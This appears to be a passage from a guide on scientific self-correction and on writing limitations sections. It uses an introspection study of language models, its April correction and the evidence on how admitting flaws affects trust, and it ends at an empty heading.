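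In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose counting a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. Under that definition, a study of introspection needs a third-party comparison.

Lederman and Mahowald created a control by changing which model the question was about. In the first-person condition, Lindsey's original, the model was asked about itself. In the third-person condition, it read a transcript in which a researcher questions "another AI model", whose only reply is "Ok.", and had to judge whether that other model had received an injected thought. The other model was fictional, and the vector was injected into the model reading the transcript, so the reading model had no evidence about the fictional one.

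The comparison tests a rival explanation called probability matching. Steering a model towards "blood" makes it assign more probability to text about blood and less to an ordinary prompt. The model could infer from the prompt's low probability that someone has interfered. This inference needs only the prompt, so under this explanation the model should infer interference equally often whether the question is about itself or about another model.

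Neither model produced any false positives without an injection. With an injection, both often produced reports that the other model had received a thought. At many layers, these reports were about as frequent as the models' reports of receiving a thought themselves, and in Qwen's later layers, at the highest strengths, they were more frequent. In March, Lederman and Mahowald took the third-person reports as evidence of probability matching. In April, they wrote that the reports suggest a general yes-bias for claims in this format and cast doubt on the first-person reports at the same layers. Both interpretations fit the data, and both count against the idea that a yes at those layers comes from introspection.

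In the early layers, however, first-person reports were ahead by as much as 51 percentage points, about a quarter of the way through Qwen's network. In Llama the largest gap was 15 points. The March version treats this gap as evidence of "direct access", a way of detecting injections that does not go through the prompt.

Lederman and Mahowald also tested whether a "modesty bias" could explain that result. The models might have used probability matching in both conditions but been more reluctant to attribute strange thoughts to someone else. To test this, they replaced the "Ok." in the conversation with the concept word, for example "Blood." Uninjected models now often judged that the other model had received a thought (58% of trials for Qwen, 29% for Llama), but still never reported one of their own. They rejected the explanation because a modesty bias would produce the reverse pattern.

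### The length of the prompt

The prompts also differed in length and format. The first-person prompt was a short live exchange, while the third-person prompt was a single long message that quoted the whole exchange, with instructions before and after it. Models would show a gap between the two conditions if they had direct access, but also if they reported fewer injections in long prompts.

The March experiment had 61,575 trials per condition for Qwen and 26,272 for Llama. All of them compared a short prompt about the model itself with a long prompt about another model, so they provided no evidence for one of these two explanations over the other. The test for modesty bias had the same difference in length.

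The missing control was a long prompt about the model itself. It needed no new vectors, almost no new code and far fewer than 61,575 trials. With 50 concepts per prompt, the 95% interval for a difference is at most about ±20 points, which is narrow enough to show whether a 51-point gap has disappeared. By the procedure above, this was a control to run before publication, because the bad outcome was plausible, would undermine a claim in the title, and was easy to check for.

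For the April version, Lederman and Mahowald wrote three such prompts, all of which kept the transcript but described it as a conversation with "yourself". One asked whether the researcher had injected a thought, one asked what the model believed on the basis of the conversation, and one asked it to answer from its "current internals". With all three, Qwen's early-layer reports fell to about the third-person level, so the gap had depended on the form of the prompt rather than the subject of the question.

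Lederman and Mahowald attribute the result to prompt length. That is the most natural reading, but the long prompts also turned a live conversation into a quoted one, which could also affect the result. Adding a few hundred words of neutral text to the live version would separate the effect of length from that of quotation. Under either explanation, the original argument for direct access would lose its main support.

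Lederman and Mahowald also tried the opposite fix, a short prompt about another model. The researcher addressed "you, Qwen" and "you, Chat" in the same conversation, and Qwen had to say whether Chat had received a thought. Third-person reports were far more common than with the long prompt, which again suggests that prompt length affects the results. They were still often significantly less common than first-person reports, which favours direct access. But they did not rely on this difference, because Chat's lines used a speaker role that the model would not normally encounter, and the results had already proved sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

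"Less confident" is a better description than "refuted", as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the failed control lowers the odds of direct access from 1:1 to 1:8. If the remaining gap is twice as likely with direct access as without it, the odds rise to 1:4. That is much lower than the March version implied, but not zero.

### What Appendix M withdraws

The correction is in Appendix M of the April version, under the heading "Direct Access?" Lederman and Mahowald state their earlier conclusion and the comparison they based it on, and say that they "lost confidence in this interpretation". They report both follow-up experiments, including the one that still favours their old view, and print the new prompts in full. Readers can therefore see which inference failed and repeat the test that undermined it.

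The appendix does not weaken another of their claims, that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning models can notice an injection without knowing which concept it was, because the evidence for this does not involve the third-person prompt. When Qwen claimed a detection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 74.8% of 4,733 cases. When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, the model reported injections about as often as before but named the right concept much less often. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones, as if the continuing injection had gradually made the model more likely to say the word.

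This claim is more robust because most of it would still hold if the reports came from yes-bias. The wrong guesses should be unrelated to the injected concept whether the reports come from yes-bias or from direct access that carries no content. If the cause is yes-bias, only the word "detection" would have to be removed. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues now cite Lederman and Mahowald for this claim when they discuss rival explanations of their own results.

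The claim was much more prominent in the March version than its withdrawal was in the April appendix. The March title includes "direct access". The abstract says "we show" that models detect injections by two separable mechanisms, one of which is direct access to internal states, and the introduction puts the conclusion in bold type. Anyone who took notes on the March version has no reason to open the April appendix. If a claim appeared in the title and abstract, its correction therefore has to appear there too.

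The change also has to be made in every passage that relied on the old interpretation. In Appendix J of the April version, Lederman and Mahowald attribute third-person reports at many layers to a general yes-bias for claims in this format. Later in the same appendix, they say the results for the cow support "genuine introspective access" in the main experiments. The two statements are compatible if different layers behave differently, but a reader who looks up only one of them will misunderstand what Lederman and Mahowald now believe.

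### The Loss-of-Confidence Project

Psychologists have tried to make this kind of correction routine. In the Loss-of-Confidence Project, Rohrer and colleagues invited researchers to submit statements about findings of their own that they no longer trusted. Each statement had to meet four conditions:

- The study had reported a new empirical finding.
- The author had lost confidence in its central result.
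- The main reason was a theoretical or methodological problem with the design or analysis, not, for example, a series of failed replications by others.
- The author took responsibility for the error.

They received 13 statements. Seven described some form of p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the favourable ones, often without realising that this invalidates the statistics. Five described methodological errors and four described invalid inferences, and some statements fell into more than one category.

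Tom Heyman's case is the closest to Lederman and Mahowald's. He had compared pairs of words that differ in the direction of their association. For example, "panda" brings "bear" to mind, but not the reverse. He later realised that the groups of words, like the long and short prompts, also differed in other ways, which undercut the study's central claim.

The good statements name the specific result and fault, and several also say what may still hold. Rebecca Willén listed the problems with her study of how Swedish courts assess credibility, including that she had coded the interviews while knowing which ones were truthful. She then named one finding she still thought was worth trying to replicate. Christopher Chabris wrote that his claims about chess masters and the right hemisphere of the brain "may be true, but not because of our experiment".

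When Julia Strand corrected her 2018 paper, she changed the title as well as the finding. The paper had reported that a circle pulsing in time with speech "reduces listening effort". While trying to extend the work, she found that a timer error had slowed the responses in the condition without the circle. The title of the 2020 replacement article says that the circle "increases listening effort" and adds "in young adults". The journal linked the old article to the new one.

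Without a clear link to the correction, the old claim keeps circulating. In January 2018 a German weekly newspaper reported the finding about noble surnames as fact, four years after Silberzahn, Simonsohn and Uhlmann had published their correction. The journalist corrected her article within a month of hearing about the correction. Rohrer and colleagues suggest that journals could publish articles in numbered versions, as preprint servers already do.

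They also surveyed 316 scientists, of whom 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. The loss was on public record in only 17% of those cases, usually in a talk, a later paper or a social media post that was not linked to the original. The respondents had answered appeals on mailing lists and social media, so the figures do not show how common this is among all scientists. The most common reason for staying silent, at 68%, was not feeling sure enough about the loss of confidence. Others thought the finding had attracted too little attention to matter (46%), did not want to hurt their co-authors (33%) or knew of no suitable place to publish (25%). About a quarter worried about how others would perceive the loss of confidence.

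Lederman and Mahowald's appendix shows that authors do not have to be sure. In it, they reported what they had believed, which result changed their minds and by how much, and they left the question of direct access open.

Machine learning has had a few places for such statements. In 2019, the NeurIPS workshop *Retrospectives* invited authors to write informal papers about what readers of their earlier papers should now know. The people running ML Retrospectives, a website for authors' critiques of their own papers, described the psychologists' project as closely related and acknowledged that the website might not succeed. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes a regular conference track that would accept criticism of one's own research as well as other people's. Researchers can also correct a preprint without any of these, by posting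 a new version with the changed claim in the abstract.

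## Writing a caveat that readers can use

Readers of a caveat need to know what the researchers did not do, which claim this affects, how far and in which direction it could shift the result, and what would settle the question. Conference rules now require most authors to write something about limitations, but authors can comply without giving any of these details.

### What the rules require

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has authors include a checklist in each paper. In its guidance on limitations, reproduced in *paper information checklist*, NeurIPS acknowledges that authors may fear reviewers will treat complete honesty as grounds for rejection. It says it would be worse for reviewers to discover limitations that the paper doesn't acknowledge, and it promises: "Reviewers will be specifically instructed to not penalize honesty concerning limitations."

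The instructions to reviewers are consistent with that promise. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) tell reviewers to give authors credit for being "up front about the limitations" of a paper and not to hold it against them. NeurIPS gave reviewers the same instruction in 2025, and added that answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not a reason to reject a paper. NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) require reviewers to consider whether authors are careful and honest about both the strengths and weaknesses of their work. Reviewers may not follow these instructions, and authors who doubt reviewers will comply still have the same reason to withhold limitations.

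The 2026 guidelines also let authors submit a paper as a "Negative Results" contribution, but a claim that failed its control doesn't qualify on that basis alone. The result has to contradict a popular belief, and the authors have to analyse why it occurred instead of just reporting that an experiment did not turn out as hoped.

Conferences on language processing go further and require a separate limitations section. EMNLP introduced the requirement in 2022 and ACL in 2023, and ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system that serves both, adopted it in December 2023. Under its current checklist, the section must be titled "Limitations" and does not count towards the page limit, which is eight pages for long papers and four for short ones. The section may contain only discussion, with "strictly no new experiments, figures or analysis", so an author who runs a missing control at the last minute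 has to report it in the main text or an appendix. The page limit also gives authors a reason to put caveats at the end of the paper, where they take no space from the results.

REFORMS, the checklist by Kapoor and colleagues for scientific studies that use machine learning, has two items on generalisability and limitations. Item 8a is "Evidence of external validity", meaning evidence that a claim holds beyond the data behind it. Item 8b is "Contexts in which the authors do not expect the study's findings to hold." Kapoor and colleagues ask authors for examples of such contexts because they think authors know best where their claims stop applying.

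Item 8b is more demanding than a general request for limitations, because the author has to predict a failure. In a study of concept injection, the author might predict that the model will probably not report injections if the prompt does not explain them. But both items are about scope, so an author could answer them fully without mentioning a confound that might explain the result in the study's own setting.

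### What 16,067 limitations sections contain

*What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen et al., 2026) collected the limitations sections of ACL and EMNLP papers from 2020 to 2025. One language model split each section into short passages, and a second labelled the passages with codes such as "Data Scarcity" or "Future Work". The second model could also propose new codes, which the researchers accepted, merged or rejected. The final list had 40 codes for limitations and 10 for other content.

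The researchers checked the labels by coding 150 sections themselves. Their agreement with one another was 0.644, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.647 with the model counted as an extra coder. The model therefore agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with one another, but that agreement is only moderate, so small differences between codes deserve little weight.

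| | Before the mandate | After the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a limitations section | Under 10% | 97.8% at EMNLP 2022, 100% at EMNLP 2025 |
| Median length of the section | 142 to 191 words | 138 to 150 words |
| Kinds of limitation per section | 1.63 at ACL 2020 | 3.02 at EMNLP 2025 |
| Sections that mention a limit of scope | About 30% in 2020 | Over 65% in 2025 |

Authors complied almost at once. Of the 15,944 papers accepted from EMNLP 2022 to EMNLP 2025, only 95 had no separate limitations section, and 50 of those discussed limitations elsewhere.

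Limitations sections did not grow as authors added more kinds of limitation. At EMNLP 2025 the median section had 139 words and the average one covered three kinds of limitation, which leaves about 46 words for each, or fewer if the author also mentions future work. That is enough to name a limitation but hardly enough to explain how it affects a result. Page limits are a poor explanation for this brevity, because the section does not count towards them.

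Most of the growth was in limits of scope, such as testing only English or only small models. The share of sections that mention the size or family of the models tested rose from 1.3% in 2020 to 17.5% in 2025. Over the whole period, 62.9% of papers reported some limit of scope. The codes closest to a missing control are much rarer. "Measurement Vulnerabilities", which covers missing baselines and missing ablation studies among other flaws, appears in 6.0% of papers. "Theoretical Gap", which covers a failure to isolate causes and confounding variables as well as a lack of mathematical theory, appears in 4.3%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the model may have filed some descriptions of confounds under other codes, but they fit the earlier point that a narrow scope is easy to admit.

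Limits of scope overtook "Methodological Constraints", meaning restrictions built into the method, almost exactly when the conference introduced the mandate. Thaeprasit and colleagues warn against concluding that the mandate made authors fall back on safe admissions, because researchers were adopting large language models at around the same time. A team that cannot afford to test the largest models has a new limit of scope to report, whatever the rules are.

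The two years are also hard to compare. Judging by the counts in the study's appendix, the 2020 figures come from only about 77 sections, whose authors chose to write them, while the later figures come from nearly all authors. A difference between the years could therefore reflect a change in who wrote the sections as well as a change in what authors write.

Interpretability papers report "Lack of Interpretability", meaning that a model's internal logic remains hard to understand, 3.31 times as often as they would if all research areas reported it at the same rate. For "Theoretical Gap", the ratio is 2.77. The overall rate is 4.3%, so roughly 12% of interpretability papers would report one. Interpretability researchers therefore seem more willing than most to say that they have not identified a cause, though most still do not say so. Neither code has an agreement score, however. "Lack of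 Interpretability" came up in only two of the 150 hand-coded sections, and "Theoretical Gap" was not yet in the codebook when people did the coding.

Most other differences between research areas were small. Only 32 of 1,160 combinations of area and limitation differed significantly from the field average. An interpretability author who copies the usual wording from recent papers will therefore mostly get sentences about languages, data sets and model sizes.

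### Soft landings and preemptive buffers

Limitations sections also contain plans, justifications and reminders of good results. Whenever a limitation stood directly next to another kind of statement, Thaeprasit and colleagues recorded which kind. They then shuffled the order of the statement codes within each paper 2,000 times to see how often each combination would occur by chance.

| Kind of statement | Position | Observed share | Share after shuffling |
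|---|---|---|---|
| Future work | Directly after a limitation | 40.2% | 32.8% |
| Justification | Directly after a limitation | 19.7% | 17.0% |
| Steps taken to reduce the problem | Directly after a limitation | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Strong results | Directly after a limitation | 4.5% | 11.8% |
| Strong results | Directly before a limitation | 17.5% | 11.8% |

In a "soft landing", the author admits a limitation, then softens it by promising future work or explaining why it was unavoidable. In a "preemptive buffer", the author states a strong result just before the admission. The buffer is most noticeable when the author admits that a method performs worse than its rivals. Authors stated strong results directly before 23.3% of these admissions, compared with 9.1% after shuffling.

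The differences are real but mostly small. Even if the statements were in random order, future work would follow a limitation about a third of the time, because authors mention future work so often. Readers also cannot infer an author's motive from the order of statements, as Thaeprasit and colleagues acknowledge. A sentence such as "the method works well on short texts but fails on long ones" puts the strong result first because that is the clearest way to say it.

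A mention of future work can be the most useful part of a caveat if it names a specific test. For example, "a test on sentences of matched length would show whether the probe detects sentiment" identifies the missing result, whereas "we leave this to future work" does not. Both would probably count as future work under the study's coding.

The harm is clearer when a plan for future work replaces the limitation. In 2025, 90 papers (1.4%) had a limitations section from which the model extracted no limitations. When the researchers read these sections, they found limitations expressed only as plans, for example that "expanding beyond A and B" remains for future exploration. A reader has to work out that the study tested only A and B. The same wording would hide an unrun control even more effectively. A reader could take "Future work could examine the role of sentence length" as an idea for another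 paper and miss that sentence length might explain the current results.

The study covers only what authors wrote in the dedicated limitations section, so it has no data on caveats in abstracts or next to results. The researchers also did not check these sections against the rest of the papers, and they say their findings capture "what is said rather than what is true". They therefore can't tell whether a section that lists five limitations omits the most important one.

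### Why authors hold back

Smith and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers and surveyed four more, and found that some held back limitations for reasons besides fear of rejection. Some participants regarded limitations as a normal part of research, while others saw them as signs of bad work and were reluctant to point them out. One left out limitations that could have harmful effects on society because other machine-learning papers do not mention them. Another said that the field values general results, so researchers overstate how general theirs are "even if it isn't necessarily true".

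Junior researchers had more trouble recognising limitations, partly because they had seen few published examples. They also found it hard to judge how much to say, and advisers had told two participants that they listed too many limitations. Experienced researchers were more confident, but two who said they had no difficulty defined limitations only as a lack of generality or robustness.

Many participants could not decide which limitation to put first. One reported that colleagues kept asking for a "Richter scale" to rank limitations by the severity of their effects. Others wondered whether to explain one limitation in depth or mention several briefly. The 46 words per limitation at EMNLP 2025 suggest that authors at these conferences usually mention several briefly.

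REAL ML, the tool that came out of the study, takes an author through a worksheet in four steps:

1. The author thinks about where limitations could have come from: constraints such as time and computing power, unforeseen problems such as failed experiments, and decisions made during the project.
2. The author lists the limitations, with the source and type of each.
3. For each one, the author writes down what the team could have done instead, with advantages and disadvantages, and what reviewers, other researchers, practitioners and people affected by the system would need to know.
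4. The author drafts the text, giving priority to the limitations with the most severe effects.

The first two steps take about 45 minutes, and the other two take at least another hour. Smith and colleagues put sources before types because participants who saw the list of types first tended to stick to the examples on it. The third step is probably the most valuable for interpretability and self-report papers, since asking what the team could have done instead is a direct way to find a control it didn't run.

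Early versions of the worksheet had a separate question about the effects of each limitation. Three of the four survey participants found it redundant, so Smith and colleagues merged it into the question about audiences. This shortens the worksheet but makes it easier for authors to skip the effect on the result, which is the part they most need a prompt for. All four participants said they felt better prepared to write about their limitations. Smith and colleagues did not test whether readers found the resulting text more useful, and they left a full evaluation to future work.

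### The parts of a usable caveat

Smith and colleagues based part of their worksheet on a procedure from medicine that Paula Ross and Nikki Zaidi published in 2019. An author following that procedure states where in the study a limitation arises, explains its possible effects, describes alternatives and why the team did not use them, and reports any steps taken to reduce the problem. The four parts recommended here are similar, but they tie the limitation to a particular claim and end with a test.

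A useful caveat begins with the specific thing the team did not do, such as "we did not test the probe on sentences of matched length." This gives readers one missing comparison to think about, whereas "there may be confounds" is true of every study.

Naming the affected claim also keeps readers from discounting the paper's other claims for the same reason. A study might report that a probe detects sentiment and that steering along the same direction makes a model's reviews more hostile. The missing test on matched sentences directly weakens the evidence for the first result, but the second comes from a separate experiment that needs its own controls. Readers who aren't told which result is affected may discount everything in the paper or nothing, depending on how cautious they are.

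The direction and size of the possible error are the hardest parts of a caveat to write, because the author usually hasn't measured them. But the author can often give a likely direction or a limit on the size. For example, reporting only the best of 15 layers tends to make a detection rate too high, and testing on concepts that are unusually hard to detect makes it too low. If the sentence-length rule from the sentiment example scores 90% alone, accuracy on matched sentences could be as low as 50%.

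A grader that nobody has checked could err in either direction, and a short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a language model decides which replies count as successful detections. It accepts a fraction s of the real successes and wrongly accepts a fraction f of the failures. Then

observed rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

which gives

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

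Suppose the observed success rate is 20% and the grader accepts 90% of real successes. If it also accepts 5% of failures, the true rate is about 18%. If it accepts 10% of failures, the true rate is 12.5%, and if it accepts 20%, the true rate is zero. Wrong acceptances have this large an effect because most of the replies are failures. If the grader instead accepts no failures but misses a fifth of real successes, an observed rate of 20% means a true rate of 25%. Authors can estimate both of the grader's error rates by checking a sample of accepted and rejected replies by hand, and then report a range for the true rate.

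Under the ACL rule, a calculation like this belongs in the main text or an appendix, and the limitations section can refer to it. If the author cannot tell which way the error goes, they should say so in the caveat. "We do not know whether this makes the rate too high or too low" is more informative than "this may affect our results".

The last part of the caveat describes the test that would settle the question, in enough detail for someone else to run it. While writing this description, an author often finds that the test would take only an afternoon, and should then usually run it.

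### Rewriting a vague caveat

The closing limitations section of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* has four items in about 160 words, close to the usual length at ACL and EMNLP. In the first, Lindsey writes that he used only one or a few prompt templates per experiment and that "Results likely depend, potentially significantly, on the choice of prompt." He is candid and clear about what he did not do, but the caveat applies equally to every experiment in the paper, and "potentially significantly" could mean a change of two percentage points or the disappearance of the effect.

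The paper contains enough information to say more. Besides the prompt behind the 20% detection rate, Lindsey tested a variant that let the model talk about any concept, and the detection rate was 18% in 50 trials. He also asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment. With this question, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested introspective awareness.

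With these figures, the caveat could read:

"We measured the 20% detection rate with one prompt, which explains that we may inject thoughts. The rate was similar (9 of 50) in a variant that kept this explanation, but much lower (2 of 50) when we asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual. The 20% figure may therefore overstate how often the model would report an injection without the explanation. Testing the same concepts with 20 wordings, half of which explain the injection, would show how much the rate depends on it."

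The new version is about three times as long as the original, but a reader can now tell that some detections did succeed and that their rate is uncertain. It also shows that some changes of wording matter more than others, at least among the few that Lindsey tried. The size of the drop remains uncertain, because 2 successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

Treating every limitation this way would make the section very long. An author can fully explain the one or two limitations that could change a main claim, and cover the languages, data sets and models in one sentence.

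### Where to put it

A caveat is most useful next to the claim, figure or example it limits. If it affects the headline claim, it should also be in the abstract. The limitations section can then collect the caveats for readers who go straight to it. Lindsey's paper has caveats in all of these places, with uneven results.

| Caveat | Where it appears | In the closing limitations section? |
|---|---|---|
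| Introspection is "highly unreliable" | Abstract and introduction | No, though the summary just before it calls the ability "quite unreliable" |
| The experiments do not directly show metacognitive representation | Beside the definition of that criterion | No |
| Lindsey cherry-picked the first detailed examples | Beside the examples | No |
| Injection puts models in an unnatural situation | Introduction | Yes |
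| Results may depend on the prompt | Beside one of the later experiments | Yes |

In the abstract of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey claims that current models have some functional introspective awareness, and in the next sentence stresses that this capacity is "highly unreliable and context-dependent". This placement works well because anyone who reads the claim also reads that the capacity often fails. The caveat would be more useful with a number, and "in about 20% of trials at the best settings" would take up little more space. Lindsey also weakens the caveat by ending the sentence with the point that the capacity may continue to develop as models improve. Lindsey is blunter in the introduction, writing that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

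That statement is the first of five caveats in the introduction. The others are that the experiments do not identify a mechanism, which could be shallow and narrow; that models may invent many of the details in their reports; that injection is unlike anything models meet in training or use; and that the results may not have the philosophical significance that introspection has in humans. The caveat about invented details is especially useful because it separates the parts of a model's answer that were verified from the parts that could not be. When Opus 4.1 said that an injected "all caps" vector was about loudness and stood out unnaturally, Lindsey could verify that the model had detected something and roughly what it was, but not the rest of the description. He repeats this caveat beside the example.

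Lindsey puts the note about cherry-picking directly after the first group of detailed examples, where a reader is most likely to take a few impressive replies as typical. He says that he chose the concepts and the injection strengths but did not generate many replies and keep the best ones, and that such examples were not especially hard to find. A few paragraphs later he repeats the experiment with 50 randomly chosen words and reports how often it succeeds, so a reader can compare the selected examples with the ordinary case. He ends the note less carefully, by calling the examples "nevertheless striking".

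The caveat about metacognitive representation is the most important of these and the easiest to miss. Lindsey states it alongside the last of his four criteria for introspective awareness. He writes that such a representation is difficult to show directly and that he does not do so. He calls this "an important limitation of our results", then points to indirect evidence from several experiments.

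The caveat is well written. Lindsey names the missing evidence, ties it to a numbered criterion and explains what the experiments offer instead. But the caveat appears only in the section on definitions, not in the abstract, the introduction's list of caveats or the closing limitations section. Someone who reads only those three parts will learn that introspective awareness is unreliable, but not that the evidence for one of its four defining criteria is indirect.

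The gap affects a term in the title, so it belongs in the abstract. One more sentence would be enough, such as "Our evidence that models represent their own states before reporting them is indirect." Smith and colleagues note that some biomedical journals already require authors to state limitations in the abstract. The ACL rule concerns only the separate limitations section, and Kapoor and colleagues allow authors to answer the REFORMS items in an appendix, so an author can comply with both without putting a caveat in the abstract.

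## How admitted flaws change readers' trust and belief

A caveat may change what readers think of the author's honesty or competence, or whether they believe the finding. Researchers measure these outcomes separately, and a caveat can affect one without the others.

Suppose the team with the sentiment probe writes that it did not test sentences of matched length, and that length alone predicts the labels as well as the probe does. Readers have reason to think the team more honest, because it volunteered something that weakens its own paper. They should also be much less sure that the probe detects sentiment. They might judge the team more or less competent, since it spotted the problem but did not fix it. If readers trust the team more but believe the finding as firmly as before, the caveat has improved the team's reputation without changing what readers think of the result.

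Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, developed a questionnaire in which readers rate an expert, such as the author of a paper, between opposite adjectives like honest and dishonest or competent and incompetent. The ratings give scores for expertise, integrity (keeping to the rules of science) and benevolence (meaning well). The questionnaire does not cover belief in a particular finding, which researchers have to ask about separately but often don't.

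### Hedged news stories

Writers can hedge by using single words such as "may" and "likely" or by disclosing a study's weaknesses, such as a missing control. *The effects of lexical and discourse-based hedging in news stories* calls the first lexical hedging and the second discourse-based hedging.

Jensen (2007), in *Simplifying Science*, asked whether leaving limitations out of news about cancer research affects the credibility of scientists and journalists. In a related experiment, Jensen (2008) had 601 people read news stories with or without the limitations of the research. Readers trusted both scientists and journalists more when the story included limitations, and more when the scientists who did the research stated them than when unaffiliated scientists did. This supports disclosing a flaw before a critic does. But the experiment measured how readers saw the people involved, so it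 doesn't show whether readers became less sure of the cancer findings.

*Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, a later study by Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues, used four news stories and 1,082 participants. Hedged stories left readers less fatalistic about cancer. This effect concerns their view of the disease and, again, does not measure belief in a particular result.

A caveat that improves an author's reputation on average may still damage it with some readers. According to the 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, studies of environmental health risks found that 25–49% of participants saw giving a range of estimates as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

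### Numerical ranges and verbal warnings

An author who can quantify uncertainty can give a range or describe the uncertainty in words. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues compared the two approaches in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In four online experiments, they asked 4,249 participants separately about their trust in the number and their trust in its source.

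In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global temperature. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate, 1,484,000 people. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third instead added that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or in the writers of the report, whereas the verbal warning reduced both.

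The table gives the pooled results of all four experiments as d, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The comparison group read the number with no stated uncertainty.

| Outcome | Range | Verbal warning |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

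If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of −0.55 means that about 65% of the time, a randomly chosen reader of the verbal warning would trust the number less than a randomly chosen reader of the plain version. For a d of −0.15, the figure is about 54%, where 50% would mean no difference.

Readers of the verbal warning, like readers of a vague caveat such as "this may affect our results", learn that something is wrong but not how wrong. The results therefore support giving a number when an author has one. The number also needs context, because halving or doubling the range in the second experiment did not significantly change how uncertain the estimate seemed. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people could not tell whether a range was large or small. An author who writes that a probe's accuracy could be as low as 50% should therefore add that guessing would also score 50%.

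Readers can overlook mild hedges. Adding "estimated" or "around" before a number did not make it seem less certain to them, so a caveat that is only a "may" in the abstract probably does little to lower their confidence in a claim.

Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the *BBC News* website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw that the rate had risen to an estimated 3.9%, with a range "between 3.7% and 4.1%", found the figure slightly more uncertain than those who saw only 3.9% (d = 0.19). They did not trust the figure or the statisticians significantly less. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found a similar result for COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect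 trust in the source.

These results are reassuring about trust in the source. The small effect on trust in the number is harder to interpret, because how much trust should change depends on how serious the uncertainty is. An unemployment rate between 3.7% and 4.1% is still close to 3.9%, so readers were right to react mildly. If they reacted as mildly to a confound that could explain an entire result, the caveat would have failed to convey how serious the problem was.

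### Admitting doubt or error

Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2016) studied reactions to an expert science blogger who had overgeneralised a result. Readers rated the blogger's expertise lower if the blogger admitted the error, but rated integrity and benevolence higher. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) point out in *No harm in being self-corrective* that the blogger's error was in describing the research, and they tested admissions about the research itself.

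In one study, 337 people read an interview with a fictional psychologist. He said either that he now doubted an old finding because the study behind it had weaknesses, or that he did not doubt it because the study had none. Readers rated the doubting researcher higher on integrity and benevolence, though the effect was small, explaining about 3% of the variance. Their ratings of his expertise and the credibility of his future research did not differ significantly.

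This comparison cannot show whether expressing doubt helped or denying it hurt. The second study therefore added a version in which the researcher described the old finding without commenting on its reliability. The table gives the average ratings from 288 readers, on scales from 1 to 6.

| | Denied any doubt | Said nothing about doubt | Expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity and benevolence | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
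| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Credibility of future research | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

Compared with saying nothing, denying doubt lowered all three ratings by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, while expressing doubt did not change any of them significantly. The researcher who expressed doubt still scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on integrity and benevolence than the one who said nothing, and with fewer than 100 readers per version on average, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. So there is fairly good evidence that overconfidence damages a researcher's reputation, and weaker evidence that volunteering doubt improves it.

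Altenmüller and colleagues asked readers about the credibility of the researcher's *future* findings. They did not report whether readers still believed the finding he had just questioned, which is the belief a caveat is meant to change. They also excluded people who had misunderstood the interview, so the results describe readers who understood what the researcher said. In the first study, 105 of the 521 people who finished failed the main comprehension checks.

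*When research is me-search* tested how disclosing a possible source of bias affects readers. Its 314 participants read about a researcher who was or was not personally affected by the research topic. They trusted the affected researcher more (d = 0.33) but did not rate the researcher's future findings as significantly more credible (d = 0.12). Here too, disclosure changed judgements of the person more clearly than judgements of the work, although a personal connection is not a flaw in a study.

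Other scientists may judge more harshly than the public. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) surveyed 281 published scientists, recruited mainly through channels in psychology. About half imagined that another laboratory had twice failed to replicate a prominent colleague's finding. In this scenario, the colleague then wrote either "it looks like I was wrong about the effect" or "I still think the effect is real". The participants rated the damage to the colleague's reputation from 1 (least) to 5 (most).

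The average was 2.09 for the colleague who admitted being wrong and 2.38 for the one who did not, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The largest difference was in suspicions about the original study, for example that the colleague had used questionable methods (2.04 against 2.55). But everyone in the scenario already knew about the failed replications, and no version had the colleague stay silent. The experiment therefore supports admitting an error once the problem is public, but does not show what happens when an author reveals a flaw nobody else has noticed.

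The other participants imagined the same events happening to their own finding, and expected much more damage (2.87 against 2.24, averaged over both responses). Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the harm. But participants imagining their own finding rated what "other scientists would" think, while those judging a colleague rated what "I would" think, so the gap could also arise because people underestimate how harsh they would be themselves. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, however, cites survey evidence that researchers who worry about a failed replication may be right to.

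### How human and machine reviewers react

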